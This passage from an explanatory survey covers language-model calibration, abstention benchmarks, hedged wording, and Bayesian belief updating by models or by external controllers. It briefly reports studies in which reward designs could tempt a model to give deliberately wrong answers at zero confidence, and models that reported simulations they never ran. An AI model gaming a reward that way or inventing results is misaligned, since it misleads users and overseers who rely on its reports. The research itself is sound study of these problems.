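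The study's main question about reinforcement learning was which features of the recipe helped, but the results were inconclusive. Comparing eight responses at a time instead of four, training on each question at several thresholds, and matching the penalty to the stated threshold raised the average score by 0.008, 0.010 and 0.036 respectively. But all three 99% intervals included zero, and the direction of each effect varied between runs. The best recipe also had a lower average score than the basic filter, 0.009 versus 0.024.

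During reinforcement learning, if every response in a group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their scores by the same amount, so the comparison between them doesn't change. The model can therefore learn directly from the threshold only when a group contains both answers and abstentions. The results don't show that reinforcement learning is worse than a selector, because the two received different training. Each reinforcement-learning run used 504 questions, while each selector used 2,000. However, the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours in total, compared with 1.9 hours for the three selectors.

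### Training a model to state its confidence

A model that states a calibrated confidence can serve users with different thresholds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q. Their reward, which they call RLCR, is 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, it is

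reward = c − (q − c)².

It may seem that such a reward would tempt the model to give answers that are certain to be wrong, since it could then state a confidence of 0 and avoid any penalty. To check, let p be the true probability that the answer is correct. The expected Brier penalty, as shown earlier, is (p − q)² + p(1 − p), so

expected reward = p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)².

The confidence q appears only in the term (p − q)², so the expected reward is highest when q = p. It then equals p², which increases with p. A model that reports q = p earns 0.49 on average for an answer that is 70% likely to be right, 0.16 for one that is 40% likely, and 0 for one that is certainly wrong. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating the true probability that it is right.

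Without the point for correctness, the expected reward for honestly reporting confidence p would be −p(1 − p). A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score as well as a correct answer with 100% confidence, and better than any answer with a confidence in between. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration could encourage this behavior.

The logarithmic score has a similar problem even with the point for correctness. An honest model would expect to earn

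p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

With one point for correctness and a logarithmic penalty on the stated confidence, the expected reward is −0.19 for an answer that is 50% likely to be right and 0 for one that is certainly wrong. A deliberately wrong answer would beat any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving more points for correctness lowers that threshold but can't remove the problem, because the difference between the logarithmic penalties for a right and a wrong answer has no upper limit. With the Brier score, that difference never exceeds 1, so one point for correctness is enough to prevent the problem.

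The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from the training questions so that the model had to recognize missing information. They then tested it on complete HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
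|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, the trained model's stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, less than half the error of the model trained only for correctness. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

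Before stating its confidence, the RLCR model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer. The analysis improved calibration, but the training reward mattered more. When the researchers told the model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the model trained only for correctness to write the same kind of analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

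Under RLCR, a model should always offer its best guess, with low confidence if necessary, because the expected reward, p², is positive for any answer with some chance of being right. RLCR therefore doesn't teach the model when to withhold an answer, and a separate rule must decide whether to show the guess. If the stated confidence is wrong on new subjects, that rule will work poorly there, as Terven and colleagues' selector did on NQ-Open.

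### How current models compare

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures models' factual recall and their willingness to abstain. It is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software and other fields. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly.

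In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it abstained from or answered partially. For Fable 5.2, this is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%.

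Of the questions that Fable 5.2 answers either correctly or wrongly, it gets about 13% wrong, even though its hallucination rate is 57%. The hallucination rate covers only questions whose answers the model doesn't know, and such questions come up less often with a model that knows more.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is useful either, because a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy can't be much above 65%, because with so few errors, a higher accuracy would have given it one of the three highest net scores, and versions of Fable 5.2 hold all three.

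Which kind of model is better depends on how much harm an error does. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%, and so gives wrong answers to 1.6% of all questions.

| | Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 60% |
| Wrong | 12% | 1.6% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 per error | 67 | 58 |
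| Score with a penalty of 3 | 43 | 55 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −29 | 46 |

The invented model scores higher than Fable 5.2 once the penalty for an error is about twice the credit for a correct answer. If Fable 5.2 could report reliable probabilities, a filter based on them might remove enough of its errors to change this result, and Fable 5.2 would still have more knowledge than the invented model.

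Scores published before October 2026 aren't comparable with these because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the original benchmark, reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 and that all but three were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. The best score has therefore risen from about 0 to 67 in a year, despite the harder questions.

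Some of the questions are public, so a developer could train a model on them. The results show little sign of this. Across 86 models, the average net score on the public questions was only 0.2 points lower than on the private ones.

### Partial answers and hedged wording

A model that is unsure of a precise answer can give a less precise one. In the earlier example of a scientist's birthday, nine of the ten answers gave a date in May, so the model could say only that the scientist was born in May. This might satisfy a casual reader, but not one who needs the exact date. AA-Omniscience counts a partial answer as neither correct nor wrong, so a model scores no better by giving one than by abstaining.

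The same idea works for long answers, where abstaining would discard many true statements along with a few false ones. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto split a response into claims and removed the least certain ones, using a calibration sample to decide how many. This let them guarantee that 80–90% of responses would be correct while keeping most of the original text.

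A model can also keep a doubtful claim and add a phrase such as "probably", but readers may not take the phrase to mean what the writer intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested phrases from the reports of the United Nations' climate panel, which defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. In samples from 24 countries, people generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the panel's definitions. A language model could likewise write "probably (about 80%)", provided the 80% is calibrated.

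Hedged wording can make people less likely to accept false answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often, and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were less likely to accept its wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

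People tend to overestimate a model's accuracy when its wording doesn't show how confident it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found this in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, where people judged answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This depends on the model hedging more when it is more likely to be wrong. If it began every answer with "I'm not sure", readers couldn't tell which answers to check.

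People may still prefer systems that sound certain. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined the human ratings that developers use in post-training and found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty. In the paper's own experiments, people also relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not it expressed certainty, so hedging doesn't always have the effect that Kim and colleagues found. Training a model on such ratings may teach it not to express uncertainty, even though people in the medical experiment did better when the system expressed it.

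## Whether to keep beliefs in the language model or in a separate program

In the invoice example, someone wrote down the hypotheses and likelihoods, and a few lines of code did the arithmetic. A language model assistant could instead revise its beliefs in its own text. It could read the email, write "about 90% likely to be genuine", then read the supplier's reply and write a new number. A developer could also train the model to do this well. Alternatively, the developer could keep the probabilities in a *controller*, which is ordinary program code around the model that chooses the next action. The controller would treat whatever the model writes as evidence, as the invoice calculation treated an authentication check.

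The choice depends partly on how well language models update beliefs by themselves, and the tests so far give mixed results.

### Coin flips and fading evidence

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested fairly small open models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model text like "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. A model that simulates the coin correctly should give "heads" a probability equal to the coin's chance of landing heads.

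Before seeing any flips, every model favored heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly helped. Models without instruction training generally gave heads a probability of about 60–80% whatever the stated bias, and instruction-trained models did only somewhat better. Showing the models three flips improved their estimates considerably, although even 100 didn't remove the error.

To study how the models update, the researchers used a sequence of 100 flips in which the coin landed heads 75% of the time for the first half and 25% for the second. A simple Bayesian estimate starts with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, adds each new flip to the counts, and takes the share of heads. This estimate matched the models' behavior better when it multiplied both counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip, which gave older flips less weight. Ordinary updating has γ = 1. The best-fitting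 values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the updates were broadly Bayesian and that most of the error came from bad priors. That seems generous to some of the models. Llama 3.1 8B had a γ of 0.88, but its instruction-trained version had 0.47. After ten heads and then one tail, ordinary updating puts the probability of heads at 85%. A γ of 0.88 gives 82%, but a γ of 0.47 gives 47%, because the latest tail outweighs the ten heads before it. Discounting older evidence makes sense if the coin may change, as this one did, but not if the evidence concerns a fixed fact. An email assistant with a γ of 0.47 would largely forget that an invoice matched an open order once it noticed the urgent tone.

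### Updating with reasoning and code

Newer models can reason before they answer, which makes a large difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) introduces a test called ProteinWorld, in which a model has to identify an invented protein from experimental results. The model receives eight candidates, their prior probabilities, and a full description of how the results depend on the protein, so Bayes' rule gives one correct set of probabilities after each experiment. The model states its probabilities, chooses the next experiment, and repeats.

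When five open models answered without reasoning, the probability they gave to the true protein was more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent. Three of the five could also reason before answering, and when they did, their probabilities were close to exact. One of these, Gemma 4 31B, matched the ideal agent throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

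In a harder version, no formula gives the likelihoods, so the model has to estimate them by simulation. Models recognized this without being told, but when they couldn't run a simulation, they made crude approximations or reported results from simulations they had never run. The invented results are hallucinations like those described earlier, except that they corrupt a belief instead of an answer. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a Python environment, it wrote and ran a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

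Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of real events, such as whether a film will score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. A model that considered this more likely than a score of at least 90% would be open to a sure loss. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, they found Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule they tested. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, they found Dutch books in 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models could apply the rules of probability when they could see their previous answers.

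If an assistant handling an invoice over several days starts a new conversation when the supplier calls back on Wednesday, it may form an opinion that conflicts with Monday's. Storing Monday's probability of 89% and the evidence behind it would prevent that.

### Direct answers and averages over cases

Another way to test a model's beliefs is to ask the same question directly and in parts. By the *law of total probability*, the probability of an event X is its probability in each possible case, averaged according to how likely the cases are:

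P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z),

where z runs over the cases. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gives the example of a fictional textile plant that may close by the end of the year. A newspaper, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that it won't. The model also sees other reports, the sources' track records, and some background figures, such as that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. From all this, the correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is

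0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

A model that gave these figures for the parts but answered 40% when asked directly would contradict itself.

Potash asked seven current models for each number in a separate conversation. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the models' own averages by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The small model Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%.

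Rewording the questions helped distinguish inconsistent beliefs from unstable answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, about 6 or 7 points near 50%. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's gaps tended to persist, so asking again wouldn't help. No single correction could remove them either, because they varied from question to question.

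A large gap is a useful warning because a tester can measure it without knowing the right answer. For every model, direct answers with large gaps were at least twice as far from the truth as those with small gaps. But the gap doesn't show which number is closer to the truth. When the gap was large, Gemini's averages were usually better than its direct answers, while the direct answers were usually better for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Over all the questions, the average was closer to the truth less than half the time for every model. So breaking a judgment into parts and having a program combine them doesn't make the judgment more accurate if the parts come from the same model.

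### Why the tests disagree

The models got different amounts of help in these tests. Gupta and colleagues read next-word probabilities from small models that had no chance to reason. In ProteinWorld, the prompt supplied every number, so a model able to reason just had to do the calculation. The models Potash tested also did well when the problem was a simple calculation, and their average gaps were at most slightly over one percentage point. The gaps were largest when the models had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers and combine several linked claims. On those questions, Gemini's average gap was equivalent to about 16 percentage points near 50%.

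The two 2026 studies measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether models are consistent across conversations. A Dutch book is possible even when the inconsistency is very small, whereas Potash measured the size of the inconsistency. Potash's models were also mostly newer, and they worked from records in the prompt instead of forecasting real events.

The studies also report different effects of reasoning, but their findings are compatible. Filbry and colleagues compared reasoning with none and found a large benefit. Potash compared different amounts of reasoning and found that models that reasoned for longer weren't more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used 400–500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent models used 4,400–7,200.

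An email assistant faces the harder kind of problem because it has to estimate the likelihoods itself, such as how often a criminal with a hijacked mailbox writes in an urgent tone. A current model can probably do the arithmetic, but its estimates may still be poor.

### Training a model on a Bayesian assistant's guesses

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to train language models to update their beliefs better. Most of the work took place at Google, and *Nature Communications* published it in 2026. In each of the five rounds of their main task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has fixed preferences about these features but never states them, so the assistant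 has to infer them from the user's choices.

The researchers wrote a program, the Bayesian assistant, that starts with equal probabilities for all 624 possible sets of preferences and updates them after each choice. It predicted the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from 45% to 51%, and human volunteers from 39% to 47%. Two of the researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen, explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that untrained models often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

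They then trained three small models on recorded conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it gave the same recommendations as the Bayesian assistant, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B after five rounds. The hotel and shopping tasks weren't part of the training.

| Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
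|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| On correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| On the Bayesian assistant's guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |

The other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, showed the same order on every task. Models learn better from the Bayesian assistant's guesses than from right answers, even though the guesses can be wrong. The right answer in the first round depends on preferences that the user hasn't yet revealed, so a model can't learn to work it out. The assistant's guess always follows from the evidence so far, and a model can learn that connection.

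The shopping result matters most for the choice between training the model and using a controller. The products had long descriptions and the users had a wide range of goals, so a Bayesian program for shopping would have been difficult to write. Models trained on flights could still apply some of what they had learned to shopping, although models trained directly on shopping did better.

The training also helped when the users were 500 real volunteers, who stated their preferences and chose flights. Accuracy was lower for every system because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences. But the trained models outperformed the Bayesian assistant, which had been designed for users who choose consistently. A program that follows Bayes' rule exactly can still do worse than an approximate method if the program's likelihoods are wrong.

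Even so, a mixed design did better on the flight task. The researchers asked a model to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, and a program chose the flight from those ratings. The program's recommendations were generally more accurate than the model's own. The trained models were also small by current standards, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the training would help larger models or models that reason before answering.

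### What the training changed inside the model

A model can imitate a Bayesian assistant's choices without having anything like its beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked for such beliefs in the trained versions of Gemma. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses matched the assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. When its recommendation differed, it tended to favor the assistant's second choice over the third.

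The researchers then trained probes to read the user's likely preferences from the models' activations. The probes worked for both versions from the middle layers onward, but the Bayesian-trained version's beliefs were closer to the correct ones. To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers altered the activations to represent a different preference, such as a strong liking for low prices. They checked whether each model's recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it shouldn't. With both kinds of case counted equally, the Bayesian-trained version passed 77% of the time and the other version 52%, which is close to chance.

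They also fed the decoded beliefs into the Bayesian assistant's formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the assistant by only 2 percentage points, to 86%, for the Bayesian-trained version, and by 9 points, to 78%, for the other version. The Bayesian-trained version's choices therefore already made nearly full use of its beliefs, and most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves. For such a model, a program that only makes the final choice would add little, but one that also updates the beliefs could add more.

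Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't produce a genuine Bayesian decision maker. The altered beliefs didn't fully control the recommendations, and the researchers had to change many positions and layers at once to have any effect. They studied only the flight task, so it isn't clear whether the model uses similar beliefs when it recommends a hotel or a shirt.

### A controller that treats the model as a source of evidence

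Papamarkou and colleagues argue that developers should put the Bayesian reasoning in the controller and leave the language model as it is. The controller needs beliefs only about whatever the next decision depends on, such as whether an invoice is genuine, and not about the model's billions of weights.

Their main example is a system that writes computer code. One part writes a function, others look up examples or check for dangerous operations, and another can run the tests. The controller stores the probability that the function will pass all its tests. After each message from a tool, it updates this belief by

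new belief ∝ old belief × (likelihood of the message)^α,

where α is a weight for how far to trust that tool. This is the tempering described earlier, with a separate power for each source.

The paper gives no numbers, so suppose that 60% of first drafts pass. Releasing working code is worth $10, releasing broken code costs $40, and discarding the code is worth nothing. Running the tests costs $4 and shows for certain whether the code works. An automatic checker finds no problems in 90% of working drafts and 45% of broken ones. A second language model, acting as a reviewer, approves 80% of working drafts and 20% of broken ones. For now, the checker and the reviewer each have a weight of 1.

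| Latest evidence | Chance that the code passes | Value of releasing it now | Value of testing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | −$10.00 | +$2.00 |
| Checker finds no problems | 75% | −$2.50 | +$3.50 |
| Reviewer approves | 92% | +$6.15 | +$5.23 |

At 75%, running the tests has an expected value of $3.50. If the controller asks the reviewer first, it can release the code after an approval and test it after a rejection, which is worth $4.10 on average. The review is therefore worth 60 cents, and the controller should request it if it costs 10 cents. After an approval, the tests would cost $4 and prevent an expected loss of only $3.08, so the controller releases the code without running them.

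Now suppose the reviewer uses the same language model that wrote the code and tends to overlook the same errors. The controller might give its verdict a weight of one half. An approval would then raise the probability only to 86%, and a rejection would lower it to 60%. Testing is the better choice in both cases, so the review wouldn't change the decision and the controller should skip it. Without the lower weight, the controller would have requested the review and, after an approval, released code that it should have tested.

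Papamarkou and colleagues suggest turning a tool's message into a likelihood by fitting a statistical model to past messages and the test results that followed. The controller can also ask a language model for a probability, provided it recalibrates the answer against outcomes. They would weight each tool by its past logarithmic scores. As written, their formula adds up these scores, which are penalties, so a tool would lose weight simply because the controller used it often. Averaging the scores would avoid this.

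The paper lists several limits. Free text is hard to convert into a likelihood, and a conversion that works now may fail when the tasks or tools change. Critics could say that the controller only moves the problem of measuring uncertainty to this conversion. Messages from related models overlap, so counting them as independent makes the controller overconfident. The paper also offers designs to build on but doesn't test a complete system.

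### Whether prompting or reinforcement learning is enough

Papamarkou and colleagues concede that good prompts often work well, especially in short tasks where mistakes are easy to fix. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence that the lack of an explicit Bayesian layer limits current agents. They expect a Bayesian controller to matter more in long, high-stakes tasks that involve many tools.

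Filbry and colleagues provide some evidence for keeping beliefs in the language model. They compared reasoning models that did the whole update themselves with BED-LLM, a system that fixes much of the probability model in advance. The results were comparable, which suggests that such strict systems may no longer be necessary. However, reasoning is an inefficient way to do arithmetic. In ProteinWorld, the models typically used thousands of tokens to recheck answers that were already correct, while a program can apply Bayes' rule almost instantly.

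Reinforcement learning can instead train a model to make good decisions without storing a probability. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B. The model had to judge probabilities from tables of past cases, weather reports or clinical notes, then choose between two actions with stated costs. The researchers knew the correct probabilities, so they could reward accurate beliefs, good decisions, or both.

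Rewarding only decisions improved the decisions, including for costs the model hadn't seen in training, but its stated probabilities improved only slightly. The gains became much smaller when the model had to state a probability before deciding. Sun and colleagues suggest the model had learned a shortcut for making decisions without using its stated beliefs. Rewarding only beliefs made the probabilities more accurate, but the decisions improved much less when the researchers asked for them in a separate conversation. Rewarding decisions and beliefs together improved both the decisions and the stated probabilities.

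Reinforcement learning can therefore be enough if a company only wants the assistant to make good decisions of the kind it was trained to make. It is less suitable if the company also wants to log the assistant's probabilities, test their calibration, or use them for a new purpose, because an assistant can make good decisions without having accurate probabilities.

The final comparison with a threshold is the easiest step to move into code. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities and asked only for the best action. With a medium amount of reasoning it chose reliably, but without reasoning it was right only 87–90% of the time.

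Filbry and colleagues doubt that strict systems are necessary, but they still want agents to keep an explicit record of their beliefs, so that the beliefs stay consistent between conversations and people can inspect them. They would have the model update the beliefs, using reasoning and code, while Papamarkou and colleagues would have the controller do it.

The controller seems the better choice for the email assistant, because the same few hypotheses apply to every invoice and the company can estimate the likelihoods from its own log instead of asking the model for them. The model can still read the email, extract the clues and point out anything that fits none of the hypotheses. When an agent is looking for the cause of an unfamiliar computer failure, nobody can list the hypotheses or likelihoods beforehand. The agent would have to get both from the model, and the controller's arithmetic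 would then be only as good as the model's guesses.

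## When an agent's actions ignore its own uncertainty

An email assistant can have accurate probabilities and still act badly. If it gives an invoice a 60% chance of being genuine and then pays it, a calibration test won't reveal the mistake, because the test only compares the 60% with how often such invoices turn out to be genuine. A controller avoids this mistake by applying the action threshold in code. But many agents have no controller and let the language model decide when to act, so it matters whether the model's confidence affects what it does.

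### Evidence that confidence guides abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When it had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. They measured its confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain if no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

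First-round confidence predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or subject did. GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%. Abstention declined gradually as confidence rose, with no strict threshold. The fitted curve implies that GPT-4o would abstain on nearly 30% of questions at 95% confidence and would answer about 20% of questions at 50% confidence.

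To test whether low confidence causes a model to abstain, the researchers changed the model's internal activations, a technique called *activation steering*. They used Gemma 3 27B because they couldn't access GPT-4o's activations. They averaged Gemma's activations for 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, then subtracted the average for 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. Adding this difference to the activations should raise Gemma's confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 7.0% when the researchers added the difference at full strength, and 66.5% when they subtracted it.

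The experiment shows that something in these activations controls abstention, but it is less clear that it is confidence. The researchers had sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference may partly represent a tendency to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the answers, but that is almost the same as abstaining less. Steering also changed accuracy very little. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered a third of the questions and 53.7% when it answered 93% of them, so its abstentions were poorly targeted at the questions it would have got wrong.

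The researchers also told the models what confidence threshold to use. GPT-4o abstained more often at higher thresholds, but it followed them only loosely. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time even at a stated threshold of about 46%. The same prompt hardly affected Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They left a Llama model out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions. Confidence can therefore guide abstention in some models, but developers can't assume it will.

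### Unpredictable questions with professional-looking data

The share-price forecasts cited earlier as an example of poor calibration come from Aggarwal's study of when models choose to make a forecast at all. Twelve models played an analyst's assistant and were asked whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. They could give a probability, search the web for information available at the time, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The price rose in half of the 40 cases. Aggarwal counted declining as the right choice because the uncertainty was aleatoric, so a search couldn't help. A second experiment used 24 cases to test whether the results depended on real data.

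| Cases | Data shown with the question | How often models answered |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | 6.5% |
| 40 | Two prices | 14.8% |
| 40 | Full set of market indicators | 54.0% |
| 40 | Full set for a different asset | 3.5% |
| 24 | Short set of indicators | 24.5% |
| 24 | Full set, all real | 37.6% |
| 24 | Full set, six indicators false | 38.3% |
| 24 | Full set, every number false | 36.8% |

Real market data might contain a little information about future prices, which could justify answering more often. To rule this out, Aggarwal replaced the numbers with the same asset's figures from another date and made them consistent with one another. The models answered as often with these false data as with the real data, so the effect came from how the data looked. In a test of seven models, the answer rate also rose with the number of indicators, from 0% with none to 5% with two, 32% with four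 and 50% with seven.

The models' stated probabilities hardly changed. In the first experiment, they were on average 4.7 percentage points away from 50% with no data and 7.7 points with the full set. This suggests that the data changed the models' actions much more than their beliefs.

It also raises the question of whether answering was a mistake. Aggarwal counts every answer as a commitment, including "52%", which tells a client almost the same thing as declining. If only answers at least 15 points away from 50% counted, the models would have committed in 7.5% of cases with the full set instead of 54.0%. However, their answers were worse forecasts than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.25. And a model whose belief has barely changed has little reason to answer with the data after declining without them.

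The models could read the data correctly. When Aggarwal showed them similar data and asked questions they could answer from it, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6, they never declined and were right 99.9% of the time. They could also recognize an unpredictable question if asked. Telling them to judge first whether the answer could be known lowered the share of cases they answered from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%.

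The averages hide large differences between models. In further tests on cryptocurrency, sports and weather, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini answered every unpredictable question when they saw the full data. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 86% of them, Grok 4.3 answered 11%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered none. A model's rate also depended on the questions. In the experiment with false data, when the models saw the full set of real data, Haiku answered 46% of the time and Opus only 12.5%.

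Most of the effect of false data came from three Claude models. Four of the other models never answered in that experiment, and three almost always did, so Aggarwal warns against applying the average to frontier models in general. The weather results are the least reliable, because ten-day forecasts have some predictive value. A model that saw a 24% chance of rain and repeated it may have been right to answer.

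### Training a model to decline

Aggarwal then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 540 made-up cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases came with irrelevant data, and matching cases came with data that settled the question, so the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw data. After training, it answered none of the original 40 unpredictable questions, whatever data it saw, and still answered all of the matching answerable ones. (With only 40 cases, the true rate of answering unpredictable questions could be as high as about 9%.)

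Aggarwal tested whether the model had simply learned to decline any question about the future. It declined none of the answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and all of the unanswerable questions about the present, such as what number a covered die shows.

The training often failed when the prompt demanded a rigid output format with a decision and a probability but no place for reasoning, and the model wrote none. Across eleven trained versions, accuracy on answerable questions was 46–78% in this format, compared with 89–99% when the prompt allowed reasoning. When versions trained on all 540 cases failed to decline an unpredictable question, they mostly asked for a useless web search. One version trained on 516 cases did worse, answering all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions with probabilities an average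 of 18.5 points from 50%. Aggarwal can't fully separate the effect of the format from that of the questions, but the drop in accuracy on easy questions suggests that the format caused the failures.

The rigid format also exposed the model's overconfidence. On answerable questions, the versions trained on all 540 cases were 84% confident on average but right only 57% of the time. The training examples used only the probabilities 90% and 10%, so they gave the model no practice in expressing moderate confidence. A developer who trains an agent to make better choices in this way should test its calibration again afterwards. The results varied considerably between training runs, and the study trained only one small model, so it doesn't show whether the method would work on a larger one.

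### Bets and searches that contradict stated beliefs

A model's choices can also contradict its stated beliefs about future events. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for the probabilities of future events and then had them bet on the same events at a prediction market's odds. If a model gives an event a 60% probability, it should bet on the event when the market's odds imply 40% and against it when they imply 80%. Six of the models always chose the right side in a warm-up with a fair coin. On real events, no model's bets matched its stated probabilities more than 79% of the time, and some strong models' bets matched less than half the time.

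A model that gave an event a 60% chance might reasonably lower its estimate to 50% after seeing market odds of 40%. But to justify betting against the event, its estimate would have to fall below 40%, and the odds alone give it no reason to go that far. The prompt also instructed the models to bet according to their own beliefs.

In a second experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that the prompt described as reliable. They were supposed to search only when unsure. Most searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some combinations of model and confidence measure, searching was almost unrelated to confidence. In a third experiment, the researchers told the models that their answers were wrong. The models sometimes gave up high-confidence answers and defended low-confidence ones.

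Better calibration hardly predicted more consistent behavior. The correlation between the two across models averaged 0.17, although seven models are too few for a precise estimate. Most of the models are old by current standards, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also measured confidence separately from the action, so the stated confidence may not have been the belief the model was using.

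An agent's confidence can also change while it works. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (ICLR 2026) reports that all the models tested were overconfident about whether they would succeed at a task, and that several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. An agent's confidence at the start may therefore be a poor guide to its confidence when it takes an irreversible step.

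### Tasks that an agent should not finish

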